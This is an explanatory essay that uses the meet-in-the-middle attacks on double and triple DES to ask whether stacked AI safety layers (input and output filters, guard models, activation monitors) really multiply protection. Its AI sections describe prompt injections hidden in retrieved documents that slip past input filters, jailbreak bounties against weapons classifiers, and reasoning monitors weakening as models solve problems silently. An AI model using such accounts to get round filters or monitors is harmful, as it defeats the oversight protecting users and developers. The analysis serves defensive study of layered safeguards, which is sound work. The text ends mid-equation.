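# Triple DES and stacked AI safety layers: when do added protections multiply?

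## Ciphers, safety layers and the claim that protections multiply

Triple DES encrypts data by applying an older cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), three times in a row. It became popular in the 1990s, as trying every possible key for single DES became affordable. Companies that build AI systems similarly surround a language model with separate safety components, or layers, so that one may stop what another lets through.

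The arguments for encrypting twice and for stacking AI safety filters use the same arithmetic. A DES key has 56 binary digits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. If a message is encrypted twice, under two independently chosen keys, an attacker seems to face 2^56 × 2^56 = 2^112 pairs of keys. Similarly, if two filters in front of a language model each miss one harmful request in ten, and the second also misses one in ten of the harmful requests that got past the first, one in a hundred gets past both.

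Multiplying the key counts overstates the strength of double DES, which is barely harder to break than single DES because an attacker can search for the two keys separately. Whether the filters do any better depends on facts about them that multiplying does not take into account.

### DES and the strength of a cipher

A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a block, which is a string of bits of fixed length, into another string of the same length. Anyone who holds the key can undo the change. DES uses 64-bit blocks. *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000) describes how DES cuts each block in half and puts the halves through sixteen rounds of mixing, with a different selection of 48 key bits in each round. The argument about doubling depends only on each key picking out one reversible scrambling of the 2^64 possible blocks, and on the output looking random, as it should, to anyone without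 the key.

Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm but not the key, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century. They then grade attacks by what else the attacker has. The attacker has at least some intercepted ciphertext (encrypted messages). In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has some of the original messages and their encryptions.

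An attacker who has a known plaintext and its ciphertext can find the key by exhaustive search, encrypting the plaintext under each possible key until the result matches the ciphertext. A wrong key produces the right 64-bit block about once in 2^64 tries, so a search through all 2^56 keys has about a 1 in 256 chance of turning up a false match. Checking a second known block will almost certainly expose it.

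The strength of a cipher in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. If that attack takes 2^56 operations, the cipher has 56 bits of security, and each further bit doubles the work. A cipher with a k-bit key has at most k bits of security, and it reaches that maximum if nobody knows a method significantly better than trying every key. Such methods exist in theory for DES. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found one in 1990 that needs 2^47 texts, and Mitsuru Matsui later found one that needs 2^43. But collecting that many texts is so difficult that, for practical purposes, the strength of DES stayed at 56 bits. Landau points out that it was faster and cheaper chips that made DES insecure.

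Critics thought from the start that a 56-bit key was too short. IBM designed the cipher in response to a public call from the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), and the original plan was for a 64-bit key. The National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, was rumoured to have pressed for the shorter key. IBM said its engineers wanted eight of the bits for error checking. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NIST, the bureau's successor, NBS published the specification in March 1975, held two public workshops on it in 1976 and issued the standard in 1977.

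NBS knew that how long a key needs to be depends on future hardware. In 1976 it held a workshop on designing a machine to recover DES keys. Participants heard a forecast that the logic on a single chip would grow from about 3,000 gates in 1975 to about 250,000 in 1981.

The best-known estimate came from Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), they argued that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. It would hold a million purpose-built chips, each testing one key per microsecond. At that combined rate of 10^12 keys a second, testing all 2^56 keys takes 20 hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost $250,000.

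A second key was attractive because, at the same speed, the million-chip machine would need some 165 trillion years to try all 2^112 pairs of keys. Cryptographers call such a chain, in which each cipher has its own independently chosen key, a cascade.

### The layers around a language model

The protections around an AI system are more varied. An input filter inspects a request before it reaches the model, and an output check inspects the answer before it reaches the user. Either may be a guard model, a separate model trained to classify prompts or responses as allowed or harmful. A probe reads the numbers inside the model as it computes and flags patterns that tend to accompany deception or harm. A rule set is ordinary code that forbids particular actions, such as payments above some limit. In human review, a person approves or rejects what the system proposes.

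None of these is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks, and monitors of internal computation as efficient at detecting deception but not robust. Human reviewers are slow and tend to trust the system too much. Developers use internal monitors anyway. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and escalates worrying signals for a closer look.

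An agent, a model that plans over many steps and uses tools such as a browser, offers more places to put a check. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) place checks throughout the agent's work. Filters screen inputs, and a verifier tests the plan against stated constraints. Permission gates and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) limit what the agent can do, and logs record the whole process for audit.

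However, a log or an unanswered alarm doesn't stop anything by itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, requires that alarms in any layered design trigger a component with the authority to intervene, early enough for the intervention to work.

The simplest way to combine layers is to give each one a veto, so a request goes through only if every layer passes it. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and the stack's joint miss rate is the share that every layer lets through.

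Because any layer can veto a request, adding layers increases false refusals, which are harmless requests that the system blocks or leaves unanswered. If five layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.98^5, or nearly 10%.

### The multiplication argument

Spelled out, the case for stacking layers runs like this:

1. Each layer stops a known share of harmful requests.
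2. The layers' errors are independent. If one layer misses a request, the next is no more likely to miss it than it would be to miss any other.
3. An attacker must beat all the layers at once, and learns nothing from beating one.
4. Therefore the protections multiply.

For a fixed collection of harmful requests, the product rule needs only the first two premises. If two layers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, their joint miss rate is m₁ times the second layer's miss rate *among the requests that the first layer missed*. If the layers are independent, that conditional rate equals m₂, which gives the product rule, m₁ × m₂. Without independence, the two one-in-ten filters might miss exactly the same requests, and the second would then add nothing. The third premise matters when there is an adversary, who has no reason to keep the collection fixed.

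Multiplying probabilities is the same thing as adding bits, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

−log₂(m₁ × m₂) = (−log₂ m₁) + (−log₂ m₂)

A filter that misses one case in ten counts as log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Two independent filters like this miss one case in a hundred, or 6.6 bits. A random guess at a DES key succeeds with probability 2^−56, or 56 bits, and a random guess at two independent keys succeeds with probability 2^−112. Safety layers are rather weak on this scale. It would take seventeen independent one-in-ten filters to match a single DES key, which critics already thought was too short in 1977.

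The comparison needs some care because a cipher's bits measure work, while a filter's bits measure a probability. Repeated attempts connect the two. If every attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, regardless of earlier results, an attacker needs a hundred attempts on average, just as someone guessing keys at random needs 2^56 guesses on average. The chance of success within ten attempts is about 10%, so a reported success rate depends on how many attempts it allows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts developers' own figures for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads, as success *within ten attempts*. By that measure, the rate has been falling but remains relatively high.

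People who recommend layers seldom put numbers on them. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) make this complaint in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and work through an example in which an insurance company's assistant has several layers with assumed detection rates. When a user directly tries to override the assistant's instructions, the model on its own lets 40% of attempts through, the input filter misses 30% and the output filter misses 50%. The product is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, so 6% of attempts succeed, and the three layers together provide about 4 bits of protection.

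The same layers do much worse when the override sits inside a document that the assistant retrieves. The input filter checks only what the user typed, so adding it lowers the success rate only from 80% to 76%. The output filter lowers it to 42%. A quarantine, in which a second model with no permissions reads the untrusted document and passes on a structured summary, lowers it to 4.2%. Requests for files that the user has no right to read pass the model and both filters every time, but access control on the documents cuts their success rate to 2%. The two filters also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

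All of these numbers are assumptions or follow from assumptions, so they illustrate the product rule but are not evidence that any real stack obeys it. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that layers built on the same family of models can fail together. The example also shows a gap in the first premise, because a miss rate depends on the population of requests as well as the layer. A layer that cannot observe some kind of attack has a miss rate of 1 for that attack and adds zero bits of protection against it, however low its average miss rate is.

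Ciphers meet the first two premises about as well as anything can. A user of double DES can make the two keys independent by choosing them with separate coin tosses. Double encryption still fails to multiply the protection, because an attacker can make progress on one key without having the other, which violates the third premise. So a defender who had somehow shown that two safety layers err independently would still need to show that an attacker can't make progress against one layer without having beaten the other.

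### Who relies on layering

Engineers call this strategy defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as using "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, others still work. The report compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. It also gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce risk substantially, although none is fully effective. For AI, it suggests combining a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Some layers lie outside the model altogether, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack.

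The word "independent" in that definition stipulates the second premise, but leaves open whether the filters and monitors on the market satisfy it. *Towards Safe World Models* proposes a weaker and more realistic requirement, that safeguards rest on *partially* independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat them all. The 2026 report also says that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Without a threshold, there is no particular joint miss rate that a stack of layers has to reach.

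Developers are nonetheless adopting defence in depth to limit the impact of individual failures, according to the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (November 2025). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) set out a version with different protections at each stage of a model's life. Sandboxes contain the model during research, alignment tests and close monitoring accompany its use inside the company, and protections against misuse and misalignment apply once outsiders can use it. Multiplying all of these together would be a mistake, because the product rule covers only layers that could stop the same event. A research sandbox, for example, does nothing to stop a harmful answer from a model already on sale.

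Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifier guards against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe how it tests them. The company rewards outsiders for finding ways past the guards, and in February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as much as all of those participants combined. In October it announced that it had met the goal with an automated system, which it compared against bounties run between April and September. It said it set the goal because it may in future face attackers more sophisticated than the bounty programme can simulate. This concern is sensible and bears on the first premise, because the share of attacks that a guard stops depends on who is attacking.

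The share can also change as models change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, now gives more of its effort to monitoring because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning may therefore catch less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this silent problem-solving than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey considers it more urgent, as a result, to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that these monitors lack robustness, but on the multiplication argument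 they are still worth including. Even a layer that misses half of what reaches it adds a full bit, provided that its misses are independent of the other layers' misses.

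## Double encryption and the meet-in-the-middle attack

Write E(K, P) for the block that results from encrypting P under the key K, and D(K, C) for the result of decrypting C under K. Double DES turns a plaintext P into

C = E(K2, E(K1, P))

where K1 and K2 are independent 56-bit keys. An attacker who knows P and C could look for the keys by trying all 2^112 pairs. Diffie and Hellman described a much shorter route in 1977, in the same article as their $20 million search machine.

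It makes use of the block that exists halfway through, after the first encryption and before the second. Call this block M. Encrypting P under K1 produces M, and so does decrypting C under K2:

E(K1, P) = M = D(K2, C)

Only the first key appears on the left, and only the second on the right. The attacker can therefore work on the two sides separately:

1. Encrypt P under every possible first key, and store each result in a table with the key that produced it.
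2. Decrypt C under every possible second key, and look up each result in the table.
3. Whenever a result is in the table, write down the two keys as a candidate pair.
4. Encrypt a second known plaintext under each candidate pair, and discard the pair if the result differs from the second known ciphertext.

The correct pair is always a candidate, because both of its keys lead to M. The last step removes the other candidates, which match only by coincidence.

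### An example with 4-bit keys

In one toy cipher, the blocks are the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the keys are the whole numbers from 0 to 15, which fit in four bits. The cipher encrypts a block by adding the key, cubing the sum, adding the key again, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101. Decryption reverses these steps, which is possible because every number from 0 to 100 has exactly one cube root modulo 101.

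Suppose that double encryption turns the block 10 into 77. The attacker encrypts 10 under all sixteen keys and decrypts 77 under all sixteen keys:

| Key | Encrypting 10 | Decrypting 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 96 |
| 1 | 19 | 12 |
| 2 | 13 | 16 |
| 3 | 79 | 95 |
| 4 | 21 | 42 |
| 5 | 47 | 58 |
| 6 | 62 | 19 |
| 7 | 72 | 14 |
| 8 | 83 | 54 |
| 9 | 0 | 62 |
| 10 | 31 | 30 |
| 11 | 81 | 62 |
| 12 | 55 | 5 |
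| 13 | 60 | 92 |
| 14 | 1 | 36 |
| 15 | 86 | 45 |

Two numbers, 19 and 62, appear in both columns of results. The match at 19 gives first key 1 and second key 6. The match at 62 gives first key 6 and second key 9 or 11. So there are three candidate key pairs, and all three turn 10 into 77.

Suppose the attacker also knows that 50 encrypts to 98. Keys 1 and 6 turn 50 into 29, and keys 6 and 9 turn it into 2. Keys 6 and 11 turn it into 98, so they are the right keys.

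Filling in the two columns took 32 cipher operations, and checking the candidates took at most six more. Trying all 256 pairs of keys would take at least 256 operations. The gap widens quickly as keys get longer. With one more bit in each key, filling in the two columns would take 64 operations, while trying every pair would take at least 1,024.

### The count for DES

With DES, the first step takes 2^56 encryptions and the second takes up to 2^56 decryptions, for a total of up to 2^57 operations. The table needs 2^56 entries.

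Comparing all 2^112 pairs of results one at a time would take as long as trying every pair of keys, but sorting avoids this. Ralph Merkle, who wrote out the attack in full in his thesis, *Secrecy, Authentication, and Public Key Systems* (1979), puts both lists into one table, sorts it by block, and looks for neighbouring entries with the same block. A hash table avoids most of the extra work of sorting. It stores each block at an address calculated from the block itself, so a lookup takes about the same time however long the table is. The attacker also needs to store only one of the lists, since they can look up each result from the other list and then discard it.

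Two unrelated 64-bit blocks are equal with probability 2^−64, so among 2^112 key pairs the attacker should expect about 2^112 / 2^64 = 2^48 false matches, or 281 trillion. Checking each match against the second known pair takes two encryptions, so checking all of them adds less than half a percent to the work. A false match passes this check with probability 2^−64, so the expected number left is 2^48 / 2^64 = 2^−16. The chance that any wrong key pair remains is therefore about one in 65,536.

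Pommerening's *Bitblock Ciphers* gives the general rule that, with l-bit keys and n-bit blocks, about 2^(2l − tn) wrong key pairs remain after testing against t known blocks, so the attacker needs roughly 2l/n known blocks. For DES this is 112/64, which rounds up to two. For the cipher IDEA, with 128-bit keys and 64-bit blocks, the number is four.

The meet-in-the-middle attack needs only two known blocks, and the attacker can do everything else on private hardware. The theoretical attacks on single DES need 2^43 or more texts from the victim. For this reason, Handschuh and Preneel (1999) argue in *On the Security of Double and 2-Key Triple Modes of Operation* that an attack with a few texts and 2^56 stored blocks is far more realistic than one that requires 2^60 or more queries to the victim's encryption device.

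### Why the work adds

Making the two keys independent does not slow the attack, because the attacker can compute M from either end after guessing only one key. Each guess at K1 gives a value for M, which the attacker can compare with the values computed from every possible K2. The attacker therefore makes 2^56 guesses on one side plus 2^56 on the other. The work would multiply only if every guess at K1 required a new set of guesses at K2.

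Merkle argued that the attack worked because the attacker could "separate the key into two halves which did not interact". He concluded that a cipher should use every key bit repeatedly and in a complicated way, as DES does with its 56 bits over sixteen rounds. He also warned that encrypting several times with any cipher is liable to be much less secure than using a cipher designed for the longer key.

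The attack doesn't depend on how DES works internally, so a perfect cipher with 56-bit keys would be just as vulnerable. *Security Amplification by Composition* (Aiello, Bellare and colleagues, 1998) examines what can be proved about double encryption with idealised ciphers of this kind. With some ciphers, a second key adds nothing. Shifting every letter of a message three places along the alphabet and then another five is the same as shifting it eight places, so an attacker can search for the single key 8 instead of two separate keys. DES does not have this weakness, since Keith Campbell and Michael Wiener proved in 1992 that double DES is not, in general, equivalent to single DES under some third key.

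How a system encrypts long messages can weaken double encryption, however. Users normally chain the blocks of a message together, starting from an initial value that is often sent unencrypted, and a double cipher can chain the blocks separately in each layer. Handschuh and Preneel examined fifteen ways of doing this and found that none is stronger than plain double encryption if the attacker knows the initial values.

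Six are weaker. In one of them, the second layer only combines the first layer's output with a stream of pseudorandom bits that depends on K2 and the initial value. Suppose the attacker obtains the encryption of three identical blocks. The first layer contributes the same value to the second and third ciphertext blocks, so combining those two blocks cancels it and leaves a value that depends only on K2. The attacker can find K2 by exhaustive search and then search for K1, which takes about 2^57 encryptions in total and requires no table.

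### The price of the table

For those six schemes, double encryption adds only one bit of security. People often say the same about double DES in general. Pommerening, for example, writes that a double cipher makes the exhaustive search only one bit longer, and that the improvement in security isn't worthwhile. This is correct as a count of cipher operations, because 2^57 is twice 2^56, but it ignores the memory needed to store a table with 72 quadrillion entries.

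In 1979, Merkle estimated the cost of storing the table. Putting 2^56 blocks of 64 bits on magnetic tape, at $15 a reel, would cost about $60 billion, or about four billion reels' worth. That is 3,000 times the cost of Diffie and Hellman's $20 million search machine. If we count that factor as security, it is equivalent to between 11 and 12 bits.

How much harder double DES is to break than single DES depends on the measure. Merkle wrote that it is no harder if complexity is time plus memory, but immediately added that the cost is somewhat higher because memory is more expensive than time. Two years later, *On the Security of Multiple Encryption* (Merkle and Hellman, 1981), the paper most people cite for the attack, stated that double encryption significantly improves security over single encryption. This is consistent with the attack, because double DES falls far short of 112 bits of security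 but is well above 56 when the cost of memory is included. Pommerening traces the name "meet in the middle" to the 1981 paper, although Merkle was already using the name in 1979, and points out that the same idea had worked against rotor machines, the electromechanical ciphers of an earlier era.

An attacker without enough memory for the whole table can use a smaller one several times. Suppose there is room for w entries. The attacker fills the table using w of the possible first keys, tries all 2^56 second keys against it, and then repeats the process with the next w first keys. This is a time-memory trade-off, since halving the table doubles the time. The full search takes about 2^112 / w operations, and on average the attacker finds the keys halfway through. Pommerening works out a similar scheme with two tables of 2^40 blocks each. It needs 2^73 encryptions, which he considers feasible,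 at least for the world's largest secret service.

This approach requires a lookup in the shared table for every decryption, so millions of processors working in parallel would spend most of their time waiting for memory.

### Collision search

*Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications* (van Oorschot and Wiener, 1996) gives a much better trade-off. Its method stores only a tiny fraction of the results but also finds matches among results it never stored.

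The attacker uses each result to choose the next key to try. They start with any 56-bit key and a label, either "first" or "second". If the label is "first", they encrypt P under the key, and if it is "second", they decrypt C under the key. Either way, they get a 64-bit block, and they use 56 of its bits as the next key and the other eight to determine the next label. Repeating these steps produces a walk that looks random through a set of 2^57 points, each of which is a key with a label.

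The walk looks random, but its rule is fixed, so the same point always has the same successor. Two walks that reach the same point therefore follow the same path from then on. They join at a collision, where two different points have the same successor. The correct keys produce one of these collisions. K1 with the label "first" and K2 with the label "second" both give M, so these two points have the same successor. Van Oorschot and Wiener call this the golden collision, and an attacker who finds it has both keys.

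To detect when two walks have joined without recording every step, the attacker runs each walk until it hits a distinguished point, one with an easily recognised feature such as eleven leading zeros. The processor then stores the walk's start point, end point and length, and begins a new walk elsewhere. Two walks that have joined end at the same distinguished point, so when an end point turns up a second time, the attacker retraces both walks from their start points until they meet and checks whether the collision is the golden one.

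In the design for double DES, walks average about 2,500 steps, so each 12-byte entry represents about 2,500 cipher operations, and the processors access the memory only once per walk instead of at every step. Because all the processors share one list of end points, any walk can collide with any other, so a million processors work a million times as fast as one. In earlier parallel methods, each processor looked only for collisions within its own walk, so a million processors would have been only a thousand times as fast as one.

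Only one of the roughly 2^56 collisions is golden, and the rest are useless. Some collisions are also much harder to hit than others, and few walks may reach the golden one. The attacker therefore changes the rule from time to time, for example by using the eight spare bits differently. This reroutes all the walks but preserves the golden collision, because both of its points still lead to M. By van Oorschot and Wiener's formula, their double-DES machine would go through about 14 million versions of the rule on average.

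With room for w entries, the expected number of steps is about

7 × 2^84 / √w

Because of the square root, halving the memory now increases the time by only 41% instead of doubling it. Handschuh and Preneel give a figure of 2^72 encryptions with 16 gigabytes of memory. This agrees with the formula, since 16 gigabytes holds about 1.4 billion entries. Reusing an ordinary table with the same number of entries would take about 2^81 encryptions.

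### How many bits double DES adds

Van Oorschot and Wiener designed a $10 million machine to run this attack. A third of the budget, the share that minimises running time, buys about 50 gigabytes of memory at their price of $50 a megabyte. The rest buys 330,000 chips, each working on sixteen keys at once. About 80% of the chips generate walks and the other 20% retrace them to locate collisions. Given two known plaintexts, the machine would find a double-DES key in an expected four years. The ordinary meet-in-the-middle attack would take more than 10,000 times as long on the same budget.

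A $10 million machine of the same period could find a single DES key in 21 minutes. Four years is about 100,000 times as long, or about 2^17. Van Oorschot and Wiener conclude that double DES offers about 17 more bits of security than single DES, for a total of 73.

Double DES adds one bit of security over single DES if we count cipher operations and ignore memory, and about 17 if we compare how long two machines with the same budget would take to break each. I don't think either number is wrong, but the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on double DES, because a real attacker has to buy the memory.

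The 17-bit advantage also depends on the attacker's budget. Doubling the budget halves the time needed to search exhaustively for a single DES key. The running time of collision search falls faster, with the budget to the power 1.5, because a bigger budget buys more memory as well as more processors. Quadrupling the budget makes the single-key search four times as fast and the attack on double DES eight times as fast, so double DES loses one bit of its advantage. By the same formula, the advantage would be only about 12 bits against an attacker with $10 billion and about 22 bits against one with $10,000.

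Van Oorschot and Wiener point out that cheaper hardware has the same effect as a bigger budget. Their figure slightly overstated the strength of double DES even when they published it, because they had assumed that memory cost $50 a megabyte, and they noted that the price was by then closer to $25.

A budget that prices processors and memory can still omit the wiring between them. Wiener's *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* works out how the cost of connecting many processors to a large memory grows with the size of the attack. One of its examples is Shanks' method for computing discrete logarithms, which, like the meet-in-the-middle attack, relies on a large table. For a group with n elements, the method takes about n^(1/2) processor steps, but its full cost grows as about n^(2/3). If n is 2^112, these figures are 2^56 and roughly 2^75. Collision search often has a significant advantage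 in full cost too, because it needs much less memory.

By any reasonable measure, double DES provides far less than the 112 bits of security that its key length suggests. At 73 bits, it falls 39 bits short, a factor of about 550 billion. Even in 1977, Diffie and Hellman did not rely on the price of memory to protect it. According to Merkle, they suggested encrypting three times with three independent keys because technology might get cheaper or someone might find a shortcut.

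## Triple DES with two keys and with three

Triple DES, as users adopted it, encrypts under the first key, decrypts under the second and encrypts under the third:

C = E(K3, D(K2, E(K1, P)))

Triple DES applies DES three times in a sequence called encrypt-decrypt-encrypt, or EDE. The decryption doesn't undo the first encryption because it uses a different key. DES decrypts by running the same sixteen rounds with the subkeys in reverse order, so decrypting a block under an unrelated key scrambles it as thoroughly as encrypting it.

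The decryption is there to make triple DES compatible with single DES. If K1, K2 and K3 are all the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave a single DES encryption. A bank could therefore replace its equipment gradually, loading one key three times into any new machine that had to communicate with an old one. Two adjacent steps also cancel if only K1 = K2 or K2 = K3, so a user who repeats a key this way by mistake is left with a 56-bit key.

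Three independent keys make a 168-bit key. Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES, proposed reusing the first key in the third step (K3 = K1), which reduces the whole key to 112 bits. Mitchell (2016), in *On the security of 2-key triple DES*, dates the proposal to 1978, and Tuchman discussed it in print in 1979. This two-key form requires no more key material than double DES. It became popular in the payments industry, and in 2016 the EMV standard for credit and debit cards still specified it.

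### Why it matters that DES is not a group

Triple DES, with either two keys or three, would be no more secure than single DES if the DES permutations (the reversible scramblings that the keys select) formed a group. Encrypting twice would then always be equivalent to encrypting once under some other key, as it is with alphabet shifts, and a search through 2^56 keys would break a chain of any length.

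In 1988, no one had published proof that DES did or did not have this weakness. Kaliski, Rivest and Sherman (1988) pointed out that the weakness would also expose single DES to a known-plaintext attack that takes about 2^28 steps on average.

Don Coppersmith of IBM had suggested a way to settle the question, and described it again in a newsgroup post, *Is DES a group?* (1992). One encrypts a message alternately under the all-zeros key and the all-ones key until the original message comes back. The number of double encryptions this takes must divide the size of any group that contains all the DES permutations. Other starting messages give other numbers, and the size of the group must be a multiple of each.

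*DES is not a Group* (Campbell and Wiener, 1992) showed that any group containing all the DES permutations must have more than 10^2499 members. DES has only 2^56 keys, or about 7 × 10^16, so its permutations cannot form a group by themselves. Extra encryptions can therefore add strength, but the proof does not establish how much.

### The chosen-plaintext attack on two keys

The ordinary meet-in-the-middle attack does not work well against two-key triple DES, because K1 is at both ends. Call the two intermediate blocks A and B:

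A = E(K1, P)  B = D(K2, A)  C = E(K1, B)

An attacker who guesses K1 can compute A from P and B from C, but then has to find a K2 that turns A into B. Each guess at K1 gives a different A, so the attacker has to repeat the search for K2 for every guess. This multiplies the work of the two searches, which double DES fails to do.

Merkle and Hellman avoided the repeated searches by keeping A fixed. Their attack, from *On the security of multiple encryption*, uses chosen plaintexts, which means that the attacker can have messages of their own choice encrypted under the secret keys. It sets A to a block of 64 zeros:

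1. Decrypt the zero block under every possible key, and store each result with its key.
2. Have the holder of the secret keys encrypt every block on this list.
3. Decrypt each returned ciphertext under the key stored with its plaintext. If that key is K1, the result is the true B.
4. Look up each result in the original list. If it is there, the key stored with it is a candidate for K2.
5. Test each candidate pair of keys on a few other known blocks.

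When the attacker reaches the correct K1, the plaintext passes through A = 0, so B is the decryption of zero under K2 and must be on the list. The attacker can use the same list for the plaintexts to submit and the possible values of B because the middle step is a decryption. If it were an encryption, the attacker would have to compute a second list.

The attack takes about 2^57 cipher operations and 2^56 words of memory, much like the attack on double DES. Merkle and Hellman concluded that two-key triple encryption is not significantly more secure than double encryption and recommended three keys.

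Their conclusion is reasonable if we count only operations and memory, but the attacks need very different amounts of data. Breaking double DES takes two known blocks, while this attack needs 2^56 chosen ones. A device that encrypted a million blocks a second for the attacker would take almost 2,300 years to supply them. Merkle and Hellman themselves called the weakness "certificational", meaning a reason not to certify the design rather than a practical way to break it. Fifteen years later, according to *Algorithm Alley*, a column in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, there was still no practical problem with the two-key form that banks were using, although a third key had benefits.

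### Known plaintexts and the shrinking margin

An attacker who can't choose the plaintexts can guess A instead. In the attack from *A Known-Plaintext Attack on Two-Key Triple Encryption* (Van Oorschot and Wiener, 1991), the attacker stores n known plaintexts and their ciphertexts in a table. The attacker then picks a random value for A and hopes that K1 turns one of the n plaintexts into it.

To test the guessed A, the attacker decrypts it under all 2^56 possible first keys and looks up each result in a table of the known plaintexts. About n/256 keys will give a plaintext in the table. For each of these keys, the attacker decrypts the matching ciphertext under the same key to get a possible B, and stores B and the key in a second table. The attacker then decrypts A under all 2^56 possible second keys and looks up the results in the second table. A match gives a candidate for both keys. If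 no candidate survives testing, the attacker picks another A.

Each value of A takes about 2^57 operations and succeeds with probability n/2^64. The expected total is therefore about

2^57 × 2^64 / n = 2^121 / n

Each doubling of the number of blocks known to the attacker reduces the cipher's strength by one bit. The attack takes 2^89 operations with 2^32 known blocks (32 gigabytes of text) and 2^81 operations with 2^40 blocks (about 8 terabytes).

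Van Oorschot and Wiener estimated that an attacker with 2^32 known blocks and a billion dollars could buy 25 machines at $40 million each, which would take about 400 million years to find the keys. Trying every pair of keys on the same budget would take 2.5 trillion years. They concluded that two-key triple DES was not vulnerable in practice, and encouraged others to reduce the running time further.

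Mitchell made the first advance on this attack 25 years later, mainly by making the data easier to collect. The known blocks can come from different key pairs, because the attacker can label each block with its source and test candidates against other blocks from that source. A successful attack then reveals one of the key pairs. Changing keys often limits how much an attacker can read after finding a pair, but it does not make the attack less likely to succeed, so it gives less protection than users had believed.

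The plaintexts can also be partly unknown. Mitchell gives the example of a format for encrypting bank-card PINs that combines an account number and a four-digit PIN in one block. An attacker who knows the account number can put all 10,000 possible plaintexts in the table with the same ciphertext. The false entries can only produce wrong candidates, which the attacker then rejects. The table grows by a factor of about 2^13, while the number of cipher operations hardly changes.

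The attacker can also halve the work because flipping every bit of a DES key and plaintext flips every bit of the ciphertext, so one test covers two values of A. This reduces the total to 2^120 / n, or 2^80 operations with 2^40 blocks. Standards bodies had long rated two-key triple DES at 80 bits, which many people considered a cautious estimate. Mitchell argued that it was realistic rather than cautious, and that the margin of safety was slim. He did not consider the cipher completely broken, but he urged users to switch at least to the three-key form.

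### Why 168 bits of key give 112 bits of strength

With three independent keys, the attacker can go back to the ordinary meet-in-the-middle attack. The block after the first encryption satisfies

E(K1, P) = E(K2, D(K3, C))

Only K1 appears on the left, so the attacker can fill a table with 2^56 entries, as for double DES. The right side depends on both K2 and K3, so the attacker has to compute it for all 2^112 pairs. Meeting after the second step instead would put two keys on the left and one on the right, so the attacker would still have to compute one side for 2^112 pairs.

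False matches are more common than with double DES but do not slow the attack much. Of the 2^168 possible key combinations, about 2^104 match the first known block by chance. Checking these takes around 1% as long as the main search. About 2^40 wrong combinations also match a second known block, and a third almost certainly eliminates them all.

The attack therefore takes about 2^112 operations, which is the strength that double DES only appeared to have. Measured in operations, a fourth independent key would add almost nothing, because the attacker could put two keys on each side. But the table would then need 2^112 entries, so an attacker with limited memory would find four keys much harder to break than three.

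Stefan Lucks improved on the three-key attack in *Attacking Triple Encryption* (1998). One of his methods reduces the attack to about 2^108 steps, which lowers the cipher's strength by four bits. Another needs only 2^90 DES encryptions, but also up to 2^113 simpler operations, about 2^32 known plaintexts and 2^88 words of memory. This memory would hold four billion times as many words as the table for attacking double DES, which Merkle priced at $60 billion in 1979.

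| Cipher | Attack | Blocks needed | DES operations | Words of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DES | Meet-in-the-middle | 2 known | 2^57 | 2^56 |
| Two-key triple DES | Merkle and Hellman | 2^56 chosen | 2^57 | 2^56 |
| Two-key triple DES | van Oorschot and Wiener | 2^32 known | 2^89 | 2^32 |
| Two-key triple DES | Mitchell, with bit-flipping | 2^32 known, from any number of keys | 2^88 | 2^32 |
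| Three-key triple DES | Meet-in-the-middle | 3 known | 2^112 | 2^56 |
| Three-key triple DES | Lucks, fewest encryptions | 2^32 known | 2^90, plus up to 2^113 simpler operations | 2^88 |

The three-key form is much stronger in practice than the two-key form, for the reason shown in the last column, though it would look barely stronger if we counted only DES operations.

### The 64-bit block

All of these attacks try to find the keys. An attacker can also exploit the block size to read parts of a message without finding any key. Encrypting a 64-bit block any number of times still gives a 64-bit block, so extra layers don't prevent this.

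The problem arises when someone encrypts a lot of data under the same keys. In the common mode called cipher block chaining, the sender combines each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. The combination is an exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If two ciphertext blocks Ci and Cj are equal, the inputs to the cipher must also have been equal:

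Pi ⊕ Ci−1 = Pj ⊕ Cj−1

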